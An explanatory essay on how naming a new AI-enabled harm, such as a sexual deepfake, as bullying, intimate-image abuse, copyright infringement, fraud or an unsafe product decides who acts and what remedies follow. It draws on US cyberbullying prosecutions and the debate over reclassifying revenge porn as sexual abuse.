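# How the choice of harm category shapes the responses to new AI misuse

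## What a harm category is and what it sets in motion

A harm category is a named class of wrong, such as bullying, fraud or sexual abuse, under which people report, judge and remedy an incident. Most incidents are easy to categorise. When someone drives off in another person's car, the owner calls it theft and rings the police. Choosing a category becomes hard when a new technology lets people harm one another in ways that existing categories only partly describe. Generative AI, software that produces images, sound or text from a short instruction, has led to several such acts. A person can now use one ordinary photograph to make a sexual deepfake, a realistic fake image or video of a real person nude or in a sexual act. They can also clone a voice from a short recording and use it to phone the speaker's parents.

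People then disagree about what to call the act. A head teacher may see bullying in an image that a prosecutor regards as a sexual offence. A category contest is a dispute over which harm category new conduct belongs to. Earlier technologies led to similar contests over cyberbullying, spam and "revenge porn", which specialists now call intimate-image abuse. The outcome matters because each category has its own definition, institutions and remedies.

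### Names, elements and severity

Many words for new misuse name it without classifying it. *Sorting Things Out* (Bowker and Star, 1999), a study of classification in medicine and government, describes a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. It contrasts this with a nomenclature, an agreed naming scheme that needs no sorting principle. For example, some streets in Paris are named after battles, others after trees or politicians.

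"Deepfake" is a name rather than a harm category. It describes how a file was made, and it covers both a forged nude and film footage altered to make a consenting actor look younger, so nobody can tell from the word alone who should act. "Intimate-image abuse" means making, sharing or threatening to share sexual images of a person without consent. It is a harm category because a police officer or a platform's moderator can act on an incident once they have placed it there. A name can become a category later if a legislature or a company attaches consequences to it.

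An element is a condition that someone must show is met before a rule applies. For example, fraud requires deception, and many definitions of bullying include repetition. The same element can mean different things in different categories. Lack of consent matters in both intimate-image abuse and copyright, but copyright requires the consent of the photograph's copyright owner, who may not be the person in the picture. If any element is missing, the claim fails, even if everyone agrees that somebody did wrong.

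Severity is a matter of degree within a category, such as whether there are one or two hundred images, or ten or a million viewers. It usually affects the penalty but not which institution is in charge. Sometimes severity also helps determine whether conduct falls within the category at all. American law on workplace harassment, for example, covers only conduct that is "severe or pervasive".

### From the label to the remedy

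First, a victim, a reporter or a moderator working through a drop-down menu applies a label. The label comes with a definition, which is a list of elements. The definition determines which institutions can act, since a prosecutor can charge only what a statute makes a crime and an employer can discipline only its own staff. Each institution then has a more or less fixed set of remedies, such as removal of the material, discipline, damages, prosecution, a ban or support for the victim. An employer can dismiss the person who made a fake image but cannot imprison that person or make a foreign website delete the file.

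The label given to a harm already contains part of the remedy. *The powers of problem definition* (Weiss, 1989) describes a problem definition as a package that includes an account of causes and consequences and a theory of how to improve matters. People who call a fake nude image bullying see its cause in a cruel relationship between two people who know each other, so discipline or mediation seems sensible to them. Those who call the app that made the image an unsafe product see the cause in a design decision and want the company to change it.

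Institutions also reshape the complaints that reach them. *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1981) argues that a court, agency or mediator determines what counts as relevant, who takes part, which norms apply and what remedies are possible. The result can be far from what the injured person wanted. Some victims of a defective product may want the manufacturer to make it safer for everyone, but courts award only money for unintentional injuries of this kind, so the demand ends in payments to a few people. Victims of job discrimination often want only the job at first, but settle for money after delay and expense wear them down. In a case that mediation trainers use, a wife has hit her husband's lover with a rock, and the police and the court deal with the assault while only the mediator addresses the marriage.

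The steps in this chain are only loosely linked. Drug abuse and child abuse have no politically legitimate defenders, yet policy on them can range from education and treatment to criminal punishment, as Baumgartner and Jones (1991) pointed out in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, the outline of their book on American policymaking. Agreeing that something is abuse therefore leaves much of the response undecided. The steps can also run backwards. A victim who wants an image taken offline by tonight may claim copyright because that claim gets files removed, whatever she thinks the wrong was. Felstiner and colleagues allow for this when they say that people choose an institution to suit their aims and that the institution then changes those aims. The sequence alone cannot prove that the label causes the response.

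### Who applies the label, and where

Before any institution hears of an incident, the injured person has to recognise it as an injury. Felstiner and colleagues call this recognition naming, the first of three steps that lead to a dispute. The second is blaming, when people hold someone else at fault and believe that something might be done. The third is claiming, when they tell that party and ask for a remedy. A dispute begins if the other side refuses, offers less or stalls. Shipyard workers who installed asbestos insulation took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing after ten years. Asbestosis became an acknowledged disease, and a ground for compensation, only when they stopped taking this for granted. Workers then blamed their employer or the maker of the insulation, and could make a claim.

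Most injuries drop out along the way, and the largest losses come early. People who blame themselves are less likely to see an experience as an injury or to complain of it, and this matters for sexual images because shame is common there. The paper describes a woman in Chicago who explained on television how she had won damages from the police after a strip search during a routine traffic stop. Hundreds of women then telephoned the station with similar stories. Her successful claim had helped them see what had happened to them as a wrong with a remedy. A recognised harm category plausibly works in the same way, by giving victims a word for what happened so that they don't have to invent one. However, the paper is a framework built on examples and on other scholars' studies. Naming is also hard to measure, as the paper acknowledges, because asking shipyard workers about their symptoms may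 itself lead them to notice that they are ill.

The sociologist Joseph Gusfield studied how Americans came to understand drink-driving in *The Culture of Public Problems* (1981). *Making visible the politics and ethics of alcohol policy research* (Moore, 2017) summarises his argument that research and policy centred on the "killer drunk" and traced accidents to the individual motorist's moral failings, leaving out social institutions and the physical environment. Roads, cars and the lack of a late bus home might have been seen as the problem instead. Gusfield called the power to define a problem in public its "ownership", and distinguished causal responsibility, which concerns what brings the problem about, from political responsibility, which concerns who is obliged to do something about it. With a fake nude image, the person who typed the instruction caused it, and so in another sense did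 the company that sold an app for undressing photographs. Whether a police force, a school or a regulator has to act depends partly on which of these causes the problem's owners have emphasised in public.

Ownership of an issue can change when its policy image changes. Political scientists use that term for the mixture of fact and emotional appeal through which the public understands an issue. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of civilian nuclear power, which a small circle of specialists controlled as long as its image was one of economic progress and technical expertise. When opponents put forward images of danger and environmental damage, outsiders felt entitled to intervene and the specialists lost control. The outcome also depends heavily on the venue, the institution in which people argue the matter out. Each venue has its own language,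 participants and limits, and different venues can accept different definitions of the same issue at the same time, so campaigners who fail in one can try another. *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones) traces the American tobacco settlement, which cost the industry hundreds of billions of dollars, to legal theories that Mississippi's attorney general promoted and others copied. The state sued for what it had spent on treating sick smokers, which made the smoker's own choice to smoke, long the industry's best defence, much less useful.

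A settled category hides the choice that went into it. London's mortality table for 1650 listed seven people simply as starved. By 1930, Bowker and Star report, the international classification of deaths treated an adult's starvation as a misfortune and a child's as a homicide. Although both had died in the same way, only the child's death now required someone to blame. In their view, every category favours one point of view and silences another, and this is worth watching because it is unavoidable.

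Bowker and Star also describe an ideal classification, which would sort by one consistent principle, put each thing in exactly one category and have a category for everything. No working system they examined met this standard, and harm categories fall far short of it. Bullying is defined by the relationship between people, fraud by the method and copyright by ownership, so one image can fit several categories and a novel act may fit none. The same word can also have different definitions. "Harassment" appears in statutes, staff handbooks and platform rules, and each defines it locally. Bowker and Star use the term "boundary object" for something that keeps a common identity across groups while each group adapts it to its own needs. The shared word lets a victim, a manager and a police officer talk about one incident, but a finding of harassment by one institution need not count as harassment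 for the next.

### The legal routes and their limits

In the United States, a legal complaint can take three main routes: criminal, civil and administrative. In a criminal case, the government prosecutes and must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and the court can fine or imprison the offender. In a civil case, the injured person sues and usually needs to show only that the claim is more likely true than not. A person who wins can get damages or an injunction, which is a court order to do or stop doing something. In an administrative case, an agency such as the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, investigates and can order a company to change its conduct. Employers and schools can also impose their own discipline alongside any of these, without going to court.

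Two First Amendment doctrines, strict scrutiny and overbreadth, limit how US lawmakers can regulate words and images. The amendment restrains government but not private employers or platforms. Some kinds of expression, including fraud, defamation and child sexual abuse material (CSAM), fall largely outside its protection. When a law singles out other speech for its content, judges generally apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. The government must show that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it. A law is overbroad if it forbids a substantial amount of protected speech along with what it may lawfully forbid. A court can strike down an overbroad law entirely, even at the request of someone whose own conduct a narrower law could have punished.

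A third limit protects companies. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of material that someone else provided, so a victim generally cannot sue a social network over a user's post. The immunity has exceptions, including federal criminal law and intellectual property law. The intellectual property exception makes copyright attractive to victims even when their injury has nothing to do with property. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) created a procedure called notice and takedown, under which a platform that receives a complaint must remove the material or face legal liability. Section 230 also does not cover material that a service helped to create, which matters when the service's own AI model generated the image.

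### One image, seven categories

Suppose a man in an insurance office copies a photograph of a colleague from her public profile, uses an app to turn it into a realistic nude, and posts the result once to a social network, where a dozen people from the office see it. He asks for no money and never does it again. The colleague's friend took the original photograph. The table outlines what follows from each category under American law, which varies by state.

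| Category | Who acts | What the complainant must prove | What the victim can get | What the category leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intimate-image abuse | Police and prosecutors; the platform | Publication without consent; often intent to harm or actual harm | Prosecution, removal; damages in some states | Often, an image that he makes and never shares |
| Bullying or workplace harassment | The employer; then a federal agency or a court | Repetition, for most definitions of bullying; severe or pervasive conduct based on sex, for harassment | Discipline of the colleague; sometimes damages from the employer | Copies online; viewers outside the office |
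| Copyright | The friend, who owns the photograph; the platform | Ownership and unauthorised copying | Removal; any damages go to the friend | The sexual nature of the injury |
| Likeness | The victim, in a civil suit | Use of her identity without consent, in many states for commercial gain | Damages, an injunction | Images that people post out of spite |
| Fraud | Police, prosecutors, the Federal Trade Commission | Deception to obtain money or property | Repayment of losses | This whole incident, since nobody lost money |
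| Unsafe product | A regulator, a state attorney general, or the victim suing the app's maker | A defect or unfair practice, and its link to the injury | Damages; a change to the app or a ban | The man who made the image |
| Protected speech | A judge, when the man or a platform raises it as a defence | Nothing at first; the government must justify its restriction | No remedy beyond her own freedom to reply | Her injury, except as a reason for the restriction |

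Protected speech is the only entry in the table that isn't a type of wrong. The table includes it because a successful claim that speech is protected can cancel the remedies in the other rows.

The victim can use more than one row at once, for example by reporting the post to the platform, complaining to her employer and going to the police. Her strongest claim for quick removal used to be copyright, which would have required her friend's cooperation. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, changed that by requiring platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It also made it a crime to publish them online without consent.

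Small changes in the facts would move the incident to a different row. If the man had demanded money to delete the picture, prosecutors could charge extortion. If he had posted an obvious cartoon, the federal law would probably not apply, because it covers only forgeries that a reasonable person could not tell from a real picture. If the victim had taken the photograph herself, she would own the copyright and could send the notice.

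## Bullying: the case of cyberbullying

Schools treated bullying as their own problem long before pupils carried phones. Most researchers still start from the definition given by Dan Olweus, the psychologist who pioneered research on bullying. Under this definition, the bully intends to hurt the victim, does so repeatedly, and has more power, through size, numbers or popularity, so the victim struggles to fight back. Olweus deliberately excluded fights between evenly matched boys and single cruel remarks. The Association for Psychological Science's *Are We Overreacting to Cyberbullies?* reports his warning that not all aggression is bullying.

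"Cyberbullying" is the usual word for bullying by phone, social network or other electronic means. All three elements of bullying became harder to apply online, though the word implies that the old category simply extends to a new medium. When American legislators made cyberbullying a crime, courts struck down two of the best-known laws.

### One post, copied many times

Of the criteria for bullying, repetition is the hardest to apply online. Suppose a pupil posts one humiliating photograph of a classmate. Other pupils copy it, and she keeps coming across it for months. *The Changing Landscape of Peer Aggression*, a research review by Davis, Reich and James, notes that a single picture can feel like repeated bullying as it stays online and reaches wider audiences. Yet the pupil who posted it acted only once, and so perhaps did everyone who forwarded it. Sexual deepfakes of classmates raise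 the same difficulty, because the harm can also begin with one file.

Researchers have mostly responded by loosening the requirement that bullying be repeated. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, a review from January 2026, reports that most now accept a single act as bullying if it does severe harm or is highly likely to be repeated. An international working group went further in the UNESCO Chair on Bullying and Cyberbullying's *School Bullying, An Inclusive Definition* (2024). The group describes bullying as a "damaging social process" that is "often repeated", and accepts that posting one harmful image can count if others are likely to share it. Judging repetition online therefore means predicting what other people will do with a post. The group says that a single offline incident does not necessarily count, and that schools should deal with it under their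 ordinary code of behaviour.

An imbalance of power is also hard to identify online, where physical size matters little. Some researchers look instead at technical skill, or at anonymity, since a victim who doesn't know who is attacking her has no obvious way to respond. But Fernández-Antelo and Cuadrado-Gordillo (2018) point out in *Divergent Perceptual Processes on Cyberbullying Between Victims and Aggressors* that skill with computers does not protect people from attack. Davis and colleagues cite research in which some online perpetrators said they were taking revenge on pupils who had bullied them at school. In such cases, a teacher who sees only the messages may mistake the weaker child for the bully.

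Intent is hard to establish online. Without the sender's face or tone of voice, a reader cannot easily tell a joke from an attack, and the sender can always call it a joke afterwards. The UNESCO group's definition omits intent, on the grounds that some children join in out of loyalty to their friends and not from a wish to hurt anyone.

Pupils also disagree about the elements, and victims emphasise different ones from aggressors. Fernández-Antelo and Cuadrado-Gordillo surveyed 2,148 pupils aged 12 to 16 in the Spanish region of Extremadura and modelled the answers of victims and aggressors separately. Victims treated the intention to harm as central, while aggressors put more weight on the imbalance of power. Some aggressors saw the behaviour as a normal and harmless way for teenagers to communicate. They counted anyone who reported one or two incidents in three months as a victim, so many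 of the victims in the study might not have met Olweus's definition.

Olweus himself thought the new word added little. *Cyberbullying across the Lifespan of Education* quotes him calling cyberbullying "an overrated phenomenon". He argued that few children suffer it and that most of those who do are also bullied face to face. The evidence on this overlap is mixed. In one study that Davis and colleagues cite, 85% of young people who had been bullied online in the past year had also been bullied at school. In another, with a nationally representative American sample, only 36% reported both kinds at the same time.

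### What a school can do with the category

Calling an incident bullying makes it a matter for the school. Staff can talk to both pupils and their parents, arrange counselling, change seating, and suspend the bully if nothing else works. They can act within days and don't need proof beyond reasonable doubt. In the 1980s, Olweus designed a prevention programme that relied on warm, involved adults, firm limits, and consistent, non-punitive sanctions. Davis and colleagues report a meta-analysis (a pooled analysis of earlier studies) in which school programmes generally reduced bullying, with longer and more intensive programmes working best. However, most of this evidence concerns face-to-face bullying, and some schools that adopted well-tested programmes still struggled.

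New York's Dignity for All Students Act of 2010 shows how a legislature can address bullying without creating a crime. It prohibited bullying on school property and at school functions, and required school boards to train staff, teach pupils civility and report incidents. It relied on school penalties, such as suspension. At first the act did not appear to cover messages that pupils sent from home. In 2012 legislators extended it to off-campus electronic communication that foreseeably risked substantial disruption at school.

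That condition limits the school's authority. A head teacher has no power over an adult, a stranger or a pupil at another school, and cannot make a website remove a file. The case that made cyberbullying a national issue in the United States involved an adult.

### The prosecution of Lori Drew

Megan Meier was a Missouri girl who took her own life in 2006, shortly before she turned fourteen. According to *How Not to Criminalize Cyberbullying* (Lidsky and Pinzon Garcia, 2012), a 49-year-old neighbour, Lori Drew, believed that Megan had been spreading rumours about Drew's daughter. With the help of an eighteen-year-old employee, Drew posed on the social network MySpace as a sixteen-year-old boy called Josh Evans. "Josh" won Megan's trust and then turned on her in a cruel message, and she died soon afterwards. The Drews had taken Megan on holiday and knew of her history of depression, according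 to *Criminal Liability for Internet Culprits* (2009), a law review note on the case.

The press called it cyberbullying. According to the same note, however, scholars who wrote about cyberbullies mostly had minors in mind and asked whether schools could discipline them, while Drew was an adult whom no school could discipline. Missouri had no law against cyberbullying, and its harassment statute had been written for letters and telephone calls, so state prosecutors concluded they had no basis for a charge.

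Federal prosecutors in Los Angeles then tried a different category, computer hacking. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, an anti-hacking law, makes it a crime to obtain information by using a computer without authorisation or beyond the authorisation given. The prosecutors reasoned that MySpace authorised people to use its computers only under its terms of service, which Drew had broken by lying about who she was. They charged her with one count of conspiracy and three felony counts under the act (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2009). To prove the felonies, they had to show that Drew used MySpace's computers without authorisation in order to commit a further crime or a civil wrong, which they alleged was the deliberate infliction of emotional distress on Megan.

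In November 2008 the jury rejected the felony charges and convicted Drew of the misdemeanour version, which required only unauthorised access. It could not agree on the conspiracy count. Drew would have been guilty even if "Josh" had been kind to Megan throughout, because the offence was misusing MySpace's computers.

Judge George Wu acquitted Drew in August 2009. In *United States v. Drew*, Wu considered whether breaking a website's terms of service is a crime under the act. He held that a conviction on that basis alone would make the law unconstitutionally vague. As Lidsky and Pinzon Garcia summarise his reasoning, Drew had no fair warning that a breach of the terms could be a crime, and the act gave the authorities no guidelines on which breaches to pursue. Anyone who gave a false age to open an account would also have been an offender, and prosecutors could have charged whomever they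 disliked.

In 2008, before the trial, Missouri amended its harassment and stalking statutes to cover electronic messages. It also required every school district to have an anti-bullying policy and school officials to report electronic harassment or stalking of their pupils. This response divided the problem between two categories. Schools continued to handle it as bullying, while prosecutors could charge it as harassment under a broader law that applies to adults as well as children.

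In May 2012, in *State v. Vaughn*, the Missouri Supreme Court struck down the broader, amended statute's provision against repeated unwanted communication but left in place its provision against acts meant to frighten or distress somebody without good cause. Two lawyers at the law firm Thompson Coburn (2012) summed up the decision in an article title as a "Right to Deliver Unwanted Speech".

### Two cyberbullying crimes and why they failed

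Other legislatures created new offences with "cyberbullying" in the name. By 2016 at least 18 states had criminal laws against cyberbullying, according to the ABA Journal's *Is cyberbullying free speech?*. The highest courts of New York and North Carolina each held that one such offence violated the First Amendment.

Albany County, New York, passed its cyberbullying law in 2010 because its legislators thought the state had failed to deal with the problem. The offence covered "any act of communicating" electronically with "no legitimate private, personal, or public purpose", if the sender intended to "harass, annoy, threaten, abuse, taunt, intimidate, torment, humiliate" or otherwise cause serious emotional injury. The penalty was up to a year in jail and a fine of $1,000. A month after the law took effect, a 16-year-old whom the courts called Marquan M. created an anonymous Facebook page,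 "Cohoes Flame". He posted photographs of classmates and other teenagers with vulgar descriptions of their supposed sexual practices and partners. He pleaded guilty but kept the right to challenge the law.

New York's highest court, the Court of Appeals, ruled for Marquan M. by five votes to two. In *People v Marquan M*, Judge Graffeo (2014) called the posts repulsive and harmful, but the court had to judge the text of the law rather than his conduct. The text protected "any minor or person", and the county had defined "person" to include companies. The law would therefore have made it a crime to telephone an adult to annoy them, or to send an email disclosing a company's private information. The First Amendment protects annoying and embarrassing speech, and the government may not decide which protected speech is "legitimate".

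The county admitted that it had written the law too broadly. It asked the judges to limit the law to three kinds of message sent to hurt a child: sexually explicit photographs, private sexual information and false sexual information. Graffeo replied that this would remove so much of the original wording that the court would be writing a new law, and that nobody reading the original text could know what the law now prohibited.

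Judge Smith, dissenting, thought the law could easily be fixed by crossing out "or person", "embarrassing" and "hate mail". He read its list of verbs as examples of ways to inflict "significant emotional harm", so wanting to annoy someone would not be enough. The court had upheld the phrase "no legitimate purpose" in an earlier stalking case. He also relied on a US Supreme Court decision that protected protesters at a soldier's funeral largely because their speech was about matters of public concern. By contrast, he thought sexual gossip about classmates concerned only its victims, who were children. Graffeo answered that the earlier New York cases dealt with stalking and repeated telephone calls, which are wrong whatever the offender says, whereas Albany had prosecuted Marquan M. for the words he wrote.

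The provision at issue in North Carolina's shorter 2009 statute made it a crime to post online "private, personal, or sexual information pertaining to a minor" with "the intent to intimidate or torment a minor". Robert Bishop, a high-school student, had joined a series of Facebook exchanges about a classmate, Dillion Price, in which several pupils, including Price, traded insults and sexual accusations. Price's mother found him very upset one night and called the police, who used undercover accounts to collect the posts. A jury convicted Bishop in 2014. The state's Court of Appeals upheld the conviction, reasoning that the statute punished conduct, namely tormenting a child, and affected speech only incidentally.

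The North Carolina Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *State v. Bishop* (2016). The court held that posting information is speech and that the law restricted speech because of its content, so the law had to pass strict scrutiny. Protecting children from online bullying was a compelling interest, but the law went much further than that interest required. *Cyberbullying Statute Struck Down*, a commentary by law professor Welty, notes that the law applied even if the child never learned of the post, and that it did not define "personal" or "torment". The state proposed that "torment" meant to annoy, pester or harass. According to the ABA Journal, the court doubted that teenagers need the criminal law to protect them from annoyance online.

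Neither crime contained much of what researchers mean by bullying, as a comparison of the elements shows.

| Definition | Intent | Repetition | Imbalance of power | Actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olweus | Required | Required | Required | Not a separate element |
| UNESCO working group | Not listed | Usual, but one shareable post can count | Required | Required |
| Albany County | Required; an intent to annoy was enough on the majority's reading | Not required | Not required | Not required |
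| North Carolina provision | Required | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The legislators called the offense bullying but did not require repetition or an imbalance of power, the two elements that separate bullying from ordinary unkindness. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Criminal Cyberbullying Statute Violates First Amendment* (2014), noted that Albany's law required no course of conduct. In North Carolina, the omission let prosecutors bring a criminal case over what looks, in the state Supreme Court's account, like a quarrel with insults on both sides. Restoring the two elements would not have been simple. If the law had required repetition, Marquan M. might have gone free because he made only one page, and a jury would have had trouble deciding who holds power in a Facebook thread.

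### A social problem and a crime

Lidsky and Pinzon Garcia predicted this kind of failure two years before the New York ruling. They argued that lawmakers reacting to tragedies had confused cyberbullying as a social problem with cyberbullying as a crime. A broad definition suits the social problem. Their example, a federal working group's definition, includes teasing, making fun of someone and spreading rumours. A school can use that definition to plan lessons and decide when to step in. As a criminal statute, it would cover the behaviour of perhaps a third of adolescents.

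Lidsky and Pinzon Garcia saw practical problems with cyberbullying laws as well as constitutional ones. A new offence may overlap with existing crimes such as making threats, which lets a prosecutor bring several charges against a teenager. States spend money passing laws and then defending them in court, and the effort can block reforms that would do more good. Lidsky and Pinzon Garcia wanted legislators to separate the behaviour that calls for education and social disapproval from the much smaller part that the law can punish. According to *Legal Scholarship Covers 'How Not to Criminalize Cyberbullying'*, a summary of their article by the free-speech organisation FIRE, cyberbullying laws are most defensible when they keep to speech that the First Amendment already leaves unprotected, such as true threats and defamation.

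Defenders of criminal laws reply that the courts in both rulings objected to bad drafting. Graffeo's opinion gives them some support, because she assumed that a state may prohibit cyberbullying of children, depending on how the law defines it, and took no position on whether a state should. Justin Patchin, a criminologist who co-directs the Cyberbullying Research Center, told the ABA Journal that legislators just have to write these laws carefully. He would still use them only after schools and parents have failed. Welty points out that *Bishop* left other parts of North Carolina's statute in force. One of them makes it a crime to build a fake profile with intent to intimidate or torment a minor. That provision fits Drew's conduct far better than an anti-hacking law does, and Welty thinks it may be easier to defend because a fake profile is a kind of fraud.

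It is less clear how much a narrower law could achieve. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who filed a brief against the North Carolina statute, distinguishes unwanted speech *to* a person, which the state can restrict as it restricts harassing telephone calls, from distressing speech *about* a person. In his view, the First Amendment protects speech about a person unless it is threatening or libellous. Much of the worst cyberbullying is speech of this kind. "Cohoes Flame" was a page about teenagers for other people to read, so a law confined to unwanted messages would have missed most of it. The narrower version that Albany County proposed in court would have covered the page, but the judges never decided whether that version was constitutional. It was also a law about sexual material and sexual privacy, and little left in it was specific to bullying.

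### "Drama" and the reluctance to report

Even a well-drafted rule depends on someone reporting the incident, and many teenagers don't call such incidents bullying. Alice Marwick and danah boyd, who study young people's use of social media, interviewed and observed teenagers across the United States over several years. boyd reprinted their newspaper article about the findings in the Social Media Collective's *The Unintended Consequences of Cyberbullying Rhetoric* (2011). When asked about bullying, teenagers said that it happened in younger grades and that there was none at their school. But they, especially the girls, described many conflicts as "drama".

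Marwick and boyd came to think that teenagers use the word "drama" to protect themselves, having first taken it for a loose term that covered bullying along with gossip, jokes and break-ups. A girl who calls an incident bullying admits that she was powerless, if she was the target, or cruel, if she was the bully. Calling it drama lets the target look down on her tormentors as desperate for attention, and lets the bully treat what she did as harmless fun. This affects what Felstiner and colleagues call naming, the step at which a person recognises an experience as an injury. The teenagers have a recognised category available but decline it because using it would lower their standing among their friends.

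Schools that ask pupils about bullying will therefore miss many of those the policy exists to help. Survey results also depend on wording. Davis and colleagues report one national study in which about 10% of 6- to 17-year-olds said they were bullied online at least monthly, and another in which 56% of people aged 14 to 24 had experienced verbal abuse through social media. The ages and time periods differ, so wording cannot account for the whole gap, but a broader question picks up behaviour that the word "bullying" leaves out.

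Marwick and boyd did not measure how many incidents go unreported because of the label, and young people may have other reasons for staying silent. Davis and colleagues suggest that they may not turn to adults because they regard some online spaces as their own. Not all teenagers avoid the word, either. *Causes of bullying among young people and protective mechanisms and preventative factors*, a 2025 review, cites research in which young people were willing to call a single hurtful incident bullying, a wider use than Olweus allowed. Using the word also does not guarantee help. Jamey Rodemeyer, a 14-year-old in New York State whose classmates tormented him for being gay, said repeatedly that he was being bullied and asked for help before his suicide in 2011. Marwick and boyd argue that schools should not press teenagers to see themselves as victims unless they can then support them, and few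 schools had enough counsellors to do so.

They recommend that adults work with the teenagers' own language and help them see when drama has serious consequences. For a reporting form, that would mean asking a pupil what somebody posted, who has seen it and whether it is still online. Staff can then look at the post and decide whether it was bullying, without the pupil first having to call herself a victim.

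## Sexual abuse: how revenge porn was reclassified

"Jane" let her boyfriend photograph her naked because he promised that nobody else would see the picture. After they broke up, he put it on a "revenge porn" website with her contact details, and strangers began to phone and email her, many of them asking for sex. The police told her he had broken no law. Her state's harassment statute required repeated conduct, and he had posted the picture only once. They might have been able to charge him if he had taken it secretly, but she had agreed to it.

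When Citron and Franks wrote *Criminalizing Revenge Porn* (2014), only six American states made it a crime to share a sexual image of an adult without that person's consent. By the time the Illinois Supreme Court decided *People v. Austin* (2019), 46 did. These laws fared much better in court than the cyberbullying laws had. But their supporters disagreed about whether the wrong was harassment, obscenity, a breach of privacy or sexual abuse, and each answer led to a different list of elements of the crime.

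### Where the older categories fell short

Harassment was the closest existing crime, but many cases fell outside it. In a New York case that Citron and Franks describe, a man posted his ex-girlfriend's nude photographs on Twitter and sent them to her employer and her sister. A judge dismissed the harassment charge because the man had not sent the photographs to the woman herself. In Florida, prosecutors charged Holly Jacobs's ex-boyfriend with cyberstalking after her pictures appeared on hundreds of websites. He said someone had hacked him, and investigators needed a warrant to search his computer to check his story. Prosecutors dropped the case because they could not justify a warrant for a misdemeanour.

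Some victims sued and won. A judge in Hawaii awarded $425,000 to a woman whose ex-boyfriend had posted her pictures on 23 adult websites. But Citron and Franks point out that most victims cannot afford a lawyer, and that those who can must usually sue under their own names and may find that the defendant has no money. Section 230 generally protects the websites from liability. A copyright notice may get a picture taken down, but they think it wrongly treats the injury as harm to property.

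Obscenity law looked more promising, because the First Amendment does not protect obscene material. Under the US Supreme Court's test, material is obscene if the average person would find that it appeals to a prurient (roughly, unhealthy) interest in sex, if it shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and if it lacks serious value. Volokh, who had opposed North Carolina's cyberbullying law, thought that nude pictures posted without consent could meet this test. *Criminalization in Context* (Barmore, 2015) developed the argument and recommended a crime that would apply regardless of who took the picture or what harm the sender intended. But an obscenity prosecutor has to prove that the picture itself is obscene. An ordinary photograph of a woman undressed in her bedroom may offend nobody, even though she can lose her job when it reaches her employer.

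### The argument for a privacy crime

Citron and Franks argue that many people ignore the limits of consent when the subject is sex, and treat a woman who shared an intimate picture with one man as if she had shared it with everyone. People generally understand these limits when the subject is money or medicine. A diner who gives a waiter her credit card has not agreed to let him go shopping with it, and a patient who confides in a doctor has not agreed to let the doctor publish what she said.

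They next argue that American law already punishes people who disclose certain true information, such as health records, without permission. A nude picture is at least as sensitive, and its release can do great harm. In a survey by the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a campaign group, more than 80% of victims reported severe emotional distress and anxiety. Over half said that their full name and social network profile appeared beside the picture. Finally, they argue that damages do not deter people who have no money to lose, whereas a criminal record might. They conclude that the disclosure itself should be a crime.

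Both sat on the campaign group's board and Franks was helping legislators draft bills, so the article is advocacy as well as scholarship. The argument about consent holds regardless of the survey's findings. The claim about deterrence is weaker, because New Jersey's law was almost ten years old and, by their own account, prosecutors had used it in only a few cases.

Citron and Franks propose a crime with two main elements. The defendant must know that the person in the picture did not consent to its disclosure, and must know that she shared it, or let someone take it, on the understanding that it would stay private. They would exempt disclosures on matters of public importance, such as Sydney Leathers's release of explicit pictures that Anthony Weiner had sent her while he was running for mayor of New York. They disagree on some details. Citron thinks prosecutors may have to prove harm for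 the law to survive an overbreadth challenge, while Franks sees no need, because other laws on sexual surveillance and abuse don't seem to require it. Franks would also convict someone who should have known there was no consent.

These elements come from privacy law, but Citron and Franks also call the conduct "a form of sexual abuse". They cite the international tribunals for Rwanda and the former Yugoslavia, which treated forced nudity as sexual violence even when nobody touched the victim.

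Critics replied that the United States already has too many crimes and too many prisoners. Citron and Franks call this a non sequitur, because the number of existing crimes has no bearing on whether this conduct is serious enough to punish. Their argument answers the complaint about the size of the criminal code, but not the worry that prosecutors will use a broad offence against people its supporters never had in mind.

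### "Image-based sexual abuse"

Clare McGlynn and Erika Rackley, two law professors in England, wanted to replace the name "revenge porn" as well as the law. In *Image-Based Sexual Abuse* (2017), they object that "revenge" draws attention to the perpetrator's motive instead of the victim's harm, and that "porn" suggests choice and legitimacy. They raise the second objection to "nonconsensual pornography" too, the term that Citron and Franks prefer. They also say that the popular name affected how legislators drafted laws, because it led some to think that an image had to be pornographic or that the sender had to be seeking sexual gratification.

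They define image-based sexual abuse as the "non-consensual creation and/or distribution of private sexual images". The definition covers images posted by an ex-partner, hacked photographs of celebrities, pictures taken up a woman's skirt, recordings of a rape, and ordinary photographs altered to look sexual, which they call "sexualised photoshopping". They argue that all these acts exploit another person's sexual identity without consent. The act injures the victim's dignity and sexual autonomy even if she feels no distress.

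Their second premise is that separate laws for each practice leave gaps. England's voyeurism offence applied only when the victim was doing something private, so it generally did not cover a man who photographed up a woman's skirt on a train. In *Beyond 'Revenge Porn'*, McGlynn, Rackley and Houghton (2017) criticise most new laws for likewise covering only vengeful ex-partners. They place all these practices on a continuum of sexual violence, an idea from the sociologist Liz Kelly. If the common feature is disregard for sexual consent, the acts belong among sexual offences. McGlynn and Rackley also favour this classification because many countries give victims of sexual offences anonymity, which victims of this abuse badly need because publicity about a case sends more people to look for the pictures.

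They also claim that the abuse causes "cultural harm" by sustaining attitudes that ignore women's consent. They accept that nobody can test this directly, but reason that attitudes to consent must come partly from the surrounding culture, so it would be surprising if image-based sexual abuse contributed nothing. This argument makes some effect plausible but doesn't establish its size. The harm to the person in the picture is enough to support the proposed offence without it.

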